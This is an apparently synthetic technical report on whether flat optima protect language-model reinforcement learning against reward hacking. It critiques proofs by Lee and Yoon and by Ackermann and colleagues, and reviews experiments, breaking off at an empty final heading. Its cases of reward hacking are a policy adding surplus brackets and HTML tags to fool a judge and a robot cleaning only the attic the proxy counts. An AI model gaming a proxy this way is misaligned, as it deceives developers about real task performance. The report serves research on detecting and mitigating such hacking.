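# Whether flatness is a meaningful robustness property under reparameterization

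## Proxy rewards, reward hacking and the meaning of a flat optimum

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until some measure of performance stops improving. The point where training settles, called an optimum, is flat if small shifts in the weights hardly change performance in any direction, and sharp if a small shift can make performance much worse. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks at flat optima perform better on data they were not trained on. Some now argue that flatness also guards against reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. Critics object that a network's weights can be rewritten to turn a flat optimum into a sharp one without changing the network's behaviour, so it is hard to see how flatness could make a system robust.

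### Proxy rewards and how policies exploit them

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. A policy produces an action, the action earns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. When the policy is a language model, the state $s$ is a prompt, the action $a$ is a whole response, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives that response. The return is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and responses:

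$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\tilde R(s,a)\right]$$

The tilde marks $\tilde R$ as a proxy reward. Designers care about the true reward $R^*$, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a reply helped the person who asked, but they can seldom compute it for every response, so they train on a proxy instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) considers three kinds of proxy: a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses; a fixed rule, such as a check that the final answer matches; and a language model acting as judge.

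Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without raising the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal version, slightly narrower because it requires the true return to fall. Two reward functions are hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

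Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally valuable rooms, but whose proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but has a true value of 2. They also proved that when all policies that can randomize their actions are allowed, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of the two is constant. Almost any proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and the practical question is whether training will find the hack.

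Ackermann and colleagues trained a small language model on school mathematics problems, with a somewhat larger model as judge. The judge saw the problem, the correct answer and the response, and returned a correctness score from 1 to 5. Without any restraint on training, the judge's scores rose sharply while the model's real accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The model had started adding surplus brackets and novel HTML tags to its responses, and the judge gave high scores to wrong answers that contained them, even though it could see the correct answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes scoring errors like this one from cases in which the scoring is reasonable but the agent finds a glitch in its environment, though the boundary between them is fuzzy.

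Lambert distinguishes this failure from overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Overfitting shows up as a gap between two sets of data on the same task. A policy that over-optimizes a proxy gets better at the proxy even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't match the intended goal. Most of the older evidence for flatness concerns overfitting.

The usual defence against reward hacking is to keep the policy close to where it started. Designers subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions:

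$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\tilde R(s,a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to it. The penalty is large when the new policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference policy would almost never give. According to Lambert, most implementations of training on human feedback still use the penalty as of 2026, although Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent recipes drop it for rule-based rewards. The KL penalty depends only on the policy's outputs, whereas flatness depends on its weights and so can change with how they are parameterized.

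### Three definitions of flatness

Most definitions of flatness come from supervised learning, where training minimizes a loss $L(\theta)$, a measure of error on labelled examples. A maximum of the return $J$ is a minimum of $-J$, so the same definitions apply to $J$ with a change of sign. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) sets out the main definitions in use.

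One version of flatness measures the volume of the largest connected region around the minimum $\theta$ in which the loss stays below $L(\theta) + \epsilon$, for a fixed tolerance $\epsilon$. The minimum is called flat if this volume is large.

Another measure of flatness uses curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial\theta_i \partial\theta_j$, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions in weight space. To compare two minima, we have to reduce the eigenvalues to a single number, commonly the trace (their sum) or the largest eigenvalue.

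The last looks for the worst loss within a ball of radius $r$ around the minimum. For a loss that is never negative, Dinh and colleagues take sharpness to be proportional to

$$\frac{\max_{\|\theta' - \theta\| \le r} \big(L(\theta') - L(\theta)\big)}{1 + L(\theta)}.$$

With a single weight, all three describe the same valley. Suppose $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, with its minimum at zero, and compare a gentle valley with a steep one:

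| Measure | Formula | $a = 1$ | $a = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the region with loss below $\epsilon = 0.02$ | $2\sqrt{2\epsilon/a}$ | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Second derivative (the whole Hessian, here) | $a$ | 1 | 100 |
| Worst loss within $r = 0.1$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}ar^2$ | 0.005 | 0.5 |

With more weights, the measures agree only partly. Close to a minimum, the worst loss in a small ball of radius $r$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}r^2$ above the minimum, so it still agrees with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$, but volume can differ from both. For example, with two weights, a minimum can be a round bowl with curvatures 1 and 1 or a trench with curvatures 100 and 0.01. The area of the low-loss region depends on the product of the curvatures, which is 1 in both cases, so the two are equally flat by volume. But the trench is a hundred times sharper by largest eigenvalue and about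 fifty times sharper by trace. Real networks can be more like the trench. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found that the loss around the sharp minima they examined rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole. A claim that flatness helps is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

### Why flatness looked useful

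In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) presented an algorithm that searched for flat regions. Their fuller 1997 paper defined a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error ..." (quoted in Dinh et al.).

One reason to want such a region is that a network in a wide valley tolerates noise in its weights, or weights stored at low precision. A related reason is that a weight that needs less precision takes fewer bits to write down. In the example above, the gentle valley is ten times as wide as the steep one, which saves about 3.3 bits for that weight. The minimum description length principle holds that models with shorter descriptions generalize better, and on that view a flat minimum should overfit less.

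Keskar and colleagues revived the idea with experiments on six image and speech classifiers. They trained each network twice, once computing each update from a small batch of 256 examples and once from a large batch containing a tenth of the training set. Large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six. On their deeper network for the CIFAR-100 image collection, accuracy fell from 63.1% with small batches to 57.8% with large ones, while their sharpness score, a variant of the worst-loss measure, rose from 12.8 to 421.8. They reasoned that small batches make the gradient noisy, and that the noise moves the weights out of narrow valleys but not wide ones.

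Part of the explanation for these results has not held up well. *Train longer, generalize better*, a 2017 follow-up, tried to close the gap between small-batch and large-batch training. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports work that traced the gap to the small number of updates in large-batch training and removed it by adapting that number. So batch size itself was probably not the cause. The association between sharp minima and poor test accuracy in Keskar and colleagues' networks still stands, but an association in six small classifiers is weak evidence that flatness improves test accuracy.

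### Training for a flat optimum

Later researchers stopped relying on noise and put flatness into the training objective. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimizing the worst loss in a ball around the current weights. Leaving aside an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, the objective of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is

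$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L(\theta + \delta).$$

Finding the exact worst point at every step would take far too much computation, so SAM takes one step of length $r$ uphill to $\theta + r\,\nabla L(\theta)/\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one. To compensate, Foret and colleagues allowed the ordinary training runs twice as many passes through the data, and SAM still did better. On CIFAR-10, for example, it cut the test error of one standard network from 2.2% to 1.6%.

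Gradient regularization penalizes the steepness of the surface at the current weights. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, write the objective as

$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2.$$

The gradient is zero at the bottom of every valley, however sharp, so the penalty is zero at all exact minima. It takes effect as training approaches a minimum. At a distance of 0.1 from the bottom, the squared gradient is 0.01 in the gentle valley above and 100 in the steep one, so training that never settles exactly at the bottom incurs a much larger penalty in the steep valley.

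Following this objective requires the gradient of a squared gradient, which is the Hessian times the gradient. Computing this product directly is slow. A finite difference approximates it faster by taking a small step of size $h$ along the gradient and measuring how much the gradient changes.

$$H(\theta)\,\nabla L(\theta) \approx \frac{\nabla L\big(\theta + h\,\nabla L(\theta)\big) - \nabla L(\theta)}{h}$$

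The ordinary update already computes $\nabla L(\theta)$, so this method adds only one more gradient computation. Karakida and colleagues count about six matrix multiplications per layer this way, against nine for the direct method. If $\gamma = h$ in the formula, the ordinary gradient cancels, leaving the gradient measured a step uphill. This is the SAM update, except that SAM fixes the length of the step.

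Reinforcement learning maximizes reward, so the gradient penalty is subtracted and the objective becomes $J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$, up to a constant factor in $\gamma$. Ackermann and colleagues tried this against reward hacking, using the same sampled responses for both gradients. The extra gradient adds little to the running time, most of which is spent generating text. In their mathematics experiments, the responses took 7.4 seconds on average to generate, and the update took 150 milliseconds with gradient regularization and 60 without.

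### Two meanings of reparameterization

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes two operations that people call "reparameterization".

A symmetry is a transformation $T$ that moves the weights $\theta$ to another point in the same weight space without changing the function the network computes, so $L(T(\theta)) = L(\theta)$. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the example of swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, which leaves the output unchanged. Swapping preserves all distances in weight space, so it does not affect flatness. Rescaling, however, can change flatness. Many networks use rectified units, which output $\max(0, z)$, so multiplying a unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In this report, function-preserving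 rescaling means multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing those of the next by $\alpha$, which keeps every output the same.

A change of coordinates is an invertible smooth map $g$ that gives each $\theta$ a new description $\psi = g(\theta)$, so the loss becomes $\hat L(\psi) = L(g^{-1}(\psi))$. For example, we can store the logarithm of a variance instead of the variance, or store the length and direction of a weight vector separately, as weight normalization does. The network is unchanged, but a small step in $\psi$ is no longer the same as a small step in $\theta$.

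Rescaling a network's weights and changing its coordinates can both alter its measured flatness without altering its behaviour, but a remedy for one may not work for the other. Kristiadi and colleagues deal only with changes of coordinates and leave symmetries such as rescaling to future work. A rescaled network gives the same optimizer a different starting point, so it may well train differently. A change of coordinates affects training only if the optimizer runs in the new coordinates.

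### Four surfaces that can be flat

Arguments about flatness and reward hacking switch between several surfaces, often within a paragraph. It helps to ask in each case what varies and what is supposed to stay fixed.

- The loss in the weights. Move the weights of a classifier, or of a reward model during its own training, and watch the error on labelled data. All the early work on flat minima concerns this surface.
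- The return in the policy's weights. Move the weights of the policy and watch the expected proxy reward. SAM and gradient regularization act on this surface when designers apply them to reinforcement learning.
- The return in actions. Leave the weights alone, disturb the actions that the policy takes, and watch the expected proxy reward.
- The reward model in its input. Here no policy is involved. Change a response slightly and watch the score $\tilde R(s,a)$ that the reward model assigns to it.

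Only the first two are surfaces over weights, so the reparameterization objection applies directly only to them. The judge's susceptibility to odd brackets concerns the last surface, since a formatting change that added nothing to the answer raised the score sharply. Applying a result about one surface to another requires a further argument. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) cites Lee and Yoon (2025), in which policies with a flatter reward surface were also more robust to disturbances in actions, states and rewards. The derivation by Ackermann and colleagues, which starts from Lee and Yoon's, assumes that actions are continuous quantities with random noise around a mean, as they might be for a robot arm.

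Text has no such natural notion of distance. Two responses may differ by only one digit, yet one may be correct and the other wrong, while two proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common. Calling a reward flat over responses therefore requires choosing a measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using distance in the internal representations of the language model being trained.

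## The argument that flat reward maxima resist reward hacking

Many reward hacks depend on a small detail of the output. The policy that got a high score from its judge by adding surplus brackets would probably lose much of that score without them, whereas a correct solution stays correct when a few words change. If most hacks are like this, a steep peak in the proxy reward is more likely to be an error in the proxy than a broad, level one is. Training methods that seek flat maxima would then avoid hacks without anyone having to identify them first.

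Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, came to the same idea from a different kind of training. Evolution strategies do not compute gradients. At each step the algorithm makes copies of the model (30 in their experiments), adds random noise to the weights of each copy, scores the copies, and moves the original weights towards the ones that scored well. This maximizes the average return over a cloud of weights around $\theta$. For noise with a small standard deviation $\tau$, that average is roughly

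$$J(\theta) + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 J(\theta).$$

The trace is negative at a curved maximum, so a sharp maximum loses more reward than a flat one. Qiu and colleagues argue that a hacked solution "usually does not have a high-quality solution distribution around it", and use this to explain why evolution strategies hacked less than ordinary reinforcement learning in their experiments. They also give an explanation that doesn't involve flatness: ordinary reinforcement learning randomizes every word, so it has more chances to find a hack.

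A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies* accepted that noise in the weights favours wide basins but doubted that this would reduce reward hacking in general. Reward hacking is a category that matters to people, but nothing in the weights or the reward function distinguishes it from honest success, so the intuition alone doesn't explain why hacks as a class should be more fragile. Two papers have tried to explain this by proving a link between flatness and robustness, and both proofs rely on assumptions about the policy and the reward.

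### From flat weights to robust actions

*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) studies simulated robots, whose actions are vectors of real numbers. The policy network outputs a mean action $\mu_\theta(s)$, and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance $\Sigma$.

They call a maximum $\theta^*$ $\mathcal{E}$-flat if the return stays exactly the same within a distance $\mathcal{E}$ of it,

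$$J(\theta^* + \epsilon) = J(\theta^*) \quad \text{for all } \|\epsilon\| \le \mathcal{E},$$

and some longer shift lowers it. A policy is $\Delta$-action-robust if the return also stays the same when a disturbance of length up to $\Delta$ hits the action at each step, and some larger disturbance lowers it. Their Proposition 1 connects the two. If $\theta^*$ is $\mathcal{E}$-flat, the policy is $\Delta^*$-action-robust, with

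$$\Delta^* \le \|M\|\,\mathcal{E} + O(\mathcal{E}^2), \qquad M = \frac{\partial \mu_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\bigg|_{\theta = \theta^*}.$$

$M$ is the Jacobian of the mean action, a matrix that converts a small shift in the weights into the resulting shift in the mean action. Its norm $\|M\|$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a shift.

In the proof, shifting the weights by $\epsilon$ moves the mean action by about $M\epsilon$, a distance of at most $\|M\|\mathcal{E}$. Moving the mean of a Gaussian is the same as adding that shift to every action drawn from it. The shifted policy therefore earns what the original policy would earn with disturbed actions, and because the reward maximum is flat, it earns as much as before. In Lee and Yoon's illustration, an agent has to get past two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. Ordinary training finds the shortest path, where a small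 disturbance can cause a collision, while training with SAM finds a path with a safer margin.

The inequality in Proposition 1 points the wrong way for a guarantee, though. It limits how large $\Delta^*$ can be, and a policy with no robustness at all, $\Delta^* = 0$, satisfies it. The proof shows that small weight shifts only produce action shifts inside a ball of radius $\|M\|\mathcal{E}$. It doesn't show that they reach every point of that ball, and in general they don't. They fill an ellipsoid, long in the directions in which the action responds strongly to the weights and short in the others. The largest ball that fits inside has a radius of about $m\mathcal{E}$, where $m$ is the smallest singular value of $M$ (the least by which $M$ stretches a shift, leaving out shifts that have no effect on the action). So what the argument supports is

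$$\Delta^* \gtrsim m\,\mathcal{E}.$$

The difference can be large. Suppose a robot has two joints, the singular values of $M$ are 10 and 0.1, and the return is flat out to $\mathcal{E} = 0.02$. The upper bound in Proposition 1 is 0.2, while the radius that flatness guarantees is 0.002. With a single action dimension, there is only one singular value, so the two radii are equal.

A disturbance can push a robot left at one step and right at the next, but a single weight shift changes the actions in all states together, in a pattern that the network determines. To cover every sequence of disturbances, $m$ has to be the smallest singular value of the matrix that stacks the Jacobians for all the states. This is never larger than the smallest singular value for any single state and could be much smaller.

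Lee and Yoon worry in an appendix that the Jacobian may be too large in a deep network, and they list common practices that keep it down, such as weight decay and gradient clipping. I think a small Jacobian is the bigger problem for the guarantee. If the actions barely respond to the weights, that alone makes the return flat over a wide region, so we can't infer from the flatness how the reward varies with the action. Rescaling the network's weights can change both $\mathcal{E}$ and $M$, so the reparameterization objection applies here too.

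Lee and Yoon also extend their result informally to changes in the reward and in the environment's dynamics. Slightly changing the reward function is like slightly changing the loss in supervised learning, so a policy at a flat maximum should keep more of its reward. Changing the dynamics sends the agent to different states, where it collects different rewards, so flatness should help there too. The argument about rewards is the relevant one for reward hacking, since we can treat the true reward as an altered version of the proxy. But that argument covers only slight changes, and in a bad hack the two rewards differ greatly.

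AIhub's *Maximum Entropy RL Provably Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) describes a proof that maximum entropy reinforcement learning maximizes a lower bound on the objective of a robust problem, in which the policy must cope with disturbances to its environment. This method trains a policy to earn a high reward while acting as randomly as possible. Lee and Yoon offer no such proof for flatness beyond disturbed actions.

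### Measuring the error of a proxy

To get from robust actions to reward hacking, Ackermann and colleagues need a measure of how wrong a proxy is. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which is also the usual basis for training reward models. It assumes that when people compare two responses, the probability that they prefer $a_1$ to $a_0$ depends only on the difference in true reward:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(R^*(s,a_1) - R^*(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

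If the two rewards are equal, people choose at random. If the rewards differ by 1, people prefer the better response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time.

Replacing $R^*$ with the proxy gives a prediction of people's choices. The Bradley-Terry loss measures how bad the prediction is, where $a_w$ is the response that people preferred and $a_l$ the one they rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT}(\tilde R) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\tilde R(s,a_w) - \tilde R(s,a_l)\big)\right].$$

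Even the true reward has a positive loss, because people's choices are partly random. The relevant quantity is therefore the excess loss, $\mathcal{L}_{BT}(\tilde R) - \mathcal{L}_{BT}(R^*)$.

The loss is averaged over pairs of responses from the current policy. This is appropriate because a reward model can be accurate on the responses it was trained on but fail on new ones the policy discovers. Ideally, designers would subtract this loss from the return during training to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. They can't, because computing the loss would require new human comparisons at every step. Ackermann and colleagues instead use the squared gradient of the return, which needs no human labels, and their theory is meant to justify this substitution.

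The theory starts from the claim that gradient regularization leads to flat maxima. By the mean value theorem, the returns at two settings of the weights differ by at most the distance between the settings times the largest gradient norm on the line between them. If the gradient stays small throughout a neighbourhood, the return is flat there.

### From flat weights to few sharp pairs

Exact flatness is unrealistic for a neural network, so Ackermann and colleagues relax Lee and Yoon's definition and let the return fall by up to $\hat L$ within the radius $\mathcal{E}$. They then consider sharp pairs, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt that are at most $\delta$ apart but whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. Let $P_{\text{sharp}}$ be the probability that two independent responses from the policy form a sharp pair. Proposition 3.3 gives an upper bound on $P_{\text{sharp}}$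 at a flat maximum, under three assumptions.

- The policy is Gaussian with a fixed covariance, so the weights control the mean action and nothing else.
- The Jacobian has full row rank, which means that some shift in the weights can move the mean action in any given direction.
- The proxy is smooth in the action: its slope changes by at most $b$ per unit of distance.

Write $D$ for the radius in action space over which the drop of at most $\hat L$ holds, and $Z$ for the policy's random noise. The result is

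$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{b}{2}D + b\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|, \qquad r = \frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{K}{\delta} - G\right), \qquad P_{\text{sharp}} \le 2\,P(\|Z\| > r),$$

provided that $K/\delta$ is larger than $G$.

The formula for $G$ follows the steps of the proof. Lee and Yoon's argument converts flatness in the weights into flatness in the action, so a step of length $D$ from the mean action lowers the proxy reward, averaged over the policy's noise, by at most $\hat L$. If this averaged reward were steep at the mean action, a step directly downhill would lose more than that, because a smooth slope can't level off at once. The averaged slope is therefore at most $\hat L/D + bD/2$. The slope of the proxy itself can exceed the averaged slope by at most $b\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$, and adding the two bounds gives $G$.

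The slope can grow by at most $b$ per unit of distance from the mean action, so it stays below $K/\delta$ out to the radius $r$. A sharp pair must therefore include at least one action outside that radius, so the probability of a sharp pair is at most twice the probability that a single action falls outside it.

In an example with a single action dimension, $b = 1$, $D = 0.2$, and $K/\delta = 1$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an average size, $\mathbb{E}|Z|$, of about 0.24.

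| Permitted drop $\hat L$ | Slope bound $G$ | Safe radius $r$ | Upper limit on $P_{\text{sharp}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.16 | none (formula exceeds 1) |

The limit depends on how flat the maximum is. Increasing the permitted drop from 0.02 to 0.06 raises the limit from 12% of pairs to 46%, and at 0.10 the proposition excludes nothing. Even for a perfectly flat maximum, the limit is 6%, because the noise sometimes moves an action far from the mean.

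The result is also sensitive to the smoothness of the proxy. If $b$ is 3 instead of 1, $G$ is already about 1.02 with no drop at all, which is more than $K/\delta$, so the proposition doesn't apply. Choosing a smaller $D$ doesn't help enough, because the limit is still above 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the proxy's errors build up gradually. It doesn't help when the proxy changes abruptly, which is a problem for an argument about sharp peaks.

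Two gaps in the proof weaken the guarantee further. One is inherited from Lee and Yoon. Like them, Ackermann and colleagues bound $D$ only from above, by $\|M\|\mathcal{E}$. For the two-jointed robot, $D$ could be as small as 0.002, and with a permitted drop of 0.02, the term $\hat L/D$ alone would be 10.

The proof's other gap is that it uses the return averaged over all prompts to go from weights to actions, then works with one fixed prompt. Flatness on average doesn't imply flatness on each prompt. With 1,000 equally likely prompts, a weight change that lowers the reward by one point on a single prompt, and leaves the rest unchanged, lowers the average by only 0.001. A policy at a flat maximum of the average return could therefore still hack the reward on a few prompts where the return is sharp.

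### From sharp pairs to reward error

The last link needs an assumption about the true reward, namely that it is Lipschitz: it changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance between responses. Two responses within $\delta$ of each other then differ in true reward by at most $\ell\delta$. In a sharp pair, their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. If $K$ is larger than $\ell\delta$, the proxy must be exaggerating the difference, and Proposition 3.4 turns the exaggeration into a minimum error:

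$$\mathcal{L}_{BT}(\tilde R) - \mathcal{L}_{BT}(R^*) \ge 2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(\ell\delta)\big)^2\, P_{\text{sharp}}.$$

The excess loss equals the average KL divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and those the proxy predicts. For a sharp pair, the two probabilities differ by at least $\sigma(K) - \sigma(\ell\delta)$. The KL divergence between two biased coins is at least twice the squared difference in their biases, and multiplying this bound by the share of sharp pairs gives the result. This part of the argument doesn't use the Gaussian policy, the Jacobian or the smoothness of the proxy, so it is more secure than Proposition 3.3.

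The guaranteed excess loss can be small, however. Continuing the example, let $\delta = K = 0.5$ and $\ell = 0.2$. The true rewards of two nearby responses then differ by at most 0.1, and each sharp pair contributes at least $2(0.622 - 0.525)^2 \approx 0.019$ to the excess loss. If 46% of pairs were sharp, the proposition would guarantee an excess loss of about 0.009. For comparison, a proxy that assigns a probability of 50% to every choice has a total loss of 0.69.

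The two propositions together don't guarantee accuracy. Flatness sets an upper limit on the number of sharp pairs, and the number of sharp pairs sets a lower limit on the error. When there are few sharp pairs, that lower limit is close to zero, but the error can still be large because flatness doesn't remove other sources of error.

A proxy equal to minus the true reward shows how large the remaining error can be. It is as smooth as the true reward, so it has no sharp pairs whenever $K$ exceeds $\ell\delta$, yet it reverses the ranking of every pair of responses with different true rewards. At any policy, the gradients of the proxy return and the true return have the same length, so gradient length can't distinguish a perfect proxy from one that reverses every ranking.

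Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a more realistic version of this separation. They measure a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of response pairs it orders correctly, and its reward variance, which is how much its scores vary across the responses the current policy is likely to give. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and variance depends on how far apart they are, so a model can be high on one and low on the other. For example, dividing the true reward by 10 preserves the order but cuts the variance by a factor of 100.

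They proved that low variance makes the training objective flat, with the gradient and higher derivatives close to zero, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes that minimum time ten times longer. Unlike the propositions above, this theorem covers policies that generate text word by word. It concerns flatness where training starts, not at the maxima where it ends, but the mechanism is the same. If a policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, the return is nearly flat around that policy, whether or not the responses deserve the score.

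How much flatness helps therefore depends on what share of a real proxy's errors are sharp, and some certainly are. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga et al., 2025) tested ten leading reward models on a standard benchmark after applying 28 kinds of edits to its prompts and responses, chosen so that the better response should remain better. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the right answer always appeared in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case. Some other edits pushed models' accuracy below chance.

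This is good evidence that sharp pairs exist, at least if responses with the same meaning count as close. We can't infer from it how common such pairs are in training, because Wu and colleagues wrote the edits themselves, whereas $P_{\text{sharp}}$ concerns pairs that a policy produces.

They also trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases, which directly flattens the reward as a function of its input instead of steering the policy towards flat regions. On the hardest set of chat questions, accuracy on edited inputs rose from 54.1% to 57.7% but accuracy on the original inputs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, so here too a less sharp reward model was not necessarily more accurate.

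Even a reward model with low measured error can be hacked. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned reward can have low error on its data and still lead to a policy with large regret, meaning that the policy's true return falls far short of the best available. This happens mainly because optimization moves the policy away from the data. Ackermann and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining the error on the current policy's own responses, but the policy keeps changing throughout training.

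### Applying the argument to text

Language models don't have Gaussian policies. A shift in the weights changes the probability of every word, and adding a fixed vector to each response couldn't produce the same effect. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose measuring distance in the model's internal representations, which is meant to capture meaning and give little weight to formatting.

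I don't think any single distance can meet all the argument's requirements. Under a distance based on meaning, a wrong answer with surplus brackets is almost the same response as the wrong answer without them. The true reward barely changes between the two while the judge's score jumps, so they form a sharp pair, as Proposition 3.4 requires. But the same jump violates the smoothness assumption in Proposition 3.3, because $b$ would have to be enormous. A distance that counts characters may make the proxy look smoother, but the true reward can then jump between neighbouring responses, so it is no longer Lipschitz with a small $\ell$. In this example, the theory therefore explains why sharp pairs mean a faulty proxy, but not why a flat maximum would avoid them.

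Ackermann and colleagues make a related concession about reasoning tasks, where one could argue that only a unique answer in a specific format deserves any reward. Such a true reward isn't continuous. They also say that their theory addresses only errors at overly sharp maxima, and that gradient regularization could do harm if the proxy has flat but wrong maxima. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, was titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the conference version they changed "Prevents" to "Mitigates", which better describes what removing one source of error could do.

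## Experiments in which flatter training reduced reward hacking

A hacked policy and a good one can earn the same proxy reward, so an experiment on hacking also has to measure something closer to the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues did this for summarization, general instruction following and mathematics, and their results are the most direct evidence that flatter training reduces hacking. Experiments on image models and evolution strategies also suggest that it does, but they measure hacking more loosely. Studies of simulated robots and of mathematical reasoning looked for benefits other than reduced hacking.

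### Flatness and reward error in the same run

The summarization experiments use TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. Ackermann and colleagues took an existing reward model with 8 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries, then trained a second reward model on those labels as the proxy. They could then compute the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the current policy's own responses at any point in training, which is the quantity their theory is about.

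The policy was Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion weights, trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. Training ran in cycles, each starting with a change to the KL penalty. Early in a cycle, the gradient grew suddenly and the reward rose fast. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the sharpness of the return and the proxy's loss fell with it.

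To estimate sharpness, they shifted the weights in 32 random directions and took the largest fall in the return:

$$S(\theta) = \max_{i \le 32}\big[J(\theta) - J(\theta + \epsilon_i)\big]$$

This score partly measures the gradient again. For a small shift $\epsilon_i$, the return falls by about $-\epsilon_i \cdot \nabla J(\theta)$ plus a curvature term. If the shifts are Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$ in each weight, the first term has a standard deviation of $\tau\|\nabla J\|$, and the largest of 32 such draws is typically about twice that. The gradient therefore adds roughly $2\tau\|\nabla J\|$ to $S$ even on a surface with no curvature, so $S$ and the gradient norm would tend to fall together anyway.

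The fall in the proxy's loss is more informative, because that loss doesn't depend on how the policy is parameterized. But every curve in this experiment follows the same cycle, so something else that changes over a cycle, such as the variety of the policy's responses, could be driving them all. Razin and colleagues proved that the gradient shrinks when a policy's likely responses all get similar scores, whether or not the scores are right.

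In a further experiment, Ackermann and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the regularization directly. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion weights under gradient penalties of different strengths. Stronger penalties led to a lower proxy loss, and the strongest brought it below its value at the start of training, which they never saw with a KL penalty. The proxy stayed fixed, so the policy must have moved to responses whose ranking the proxy predicts better. That could mean the proxy is more accurate there, or just that the responses differ more in quality and are easier to rank. The excess loss used in their theory would account for differences in how hard the responses are to rank, but they report the total loss.

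### Resetting the reference policy

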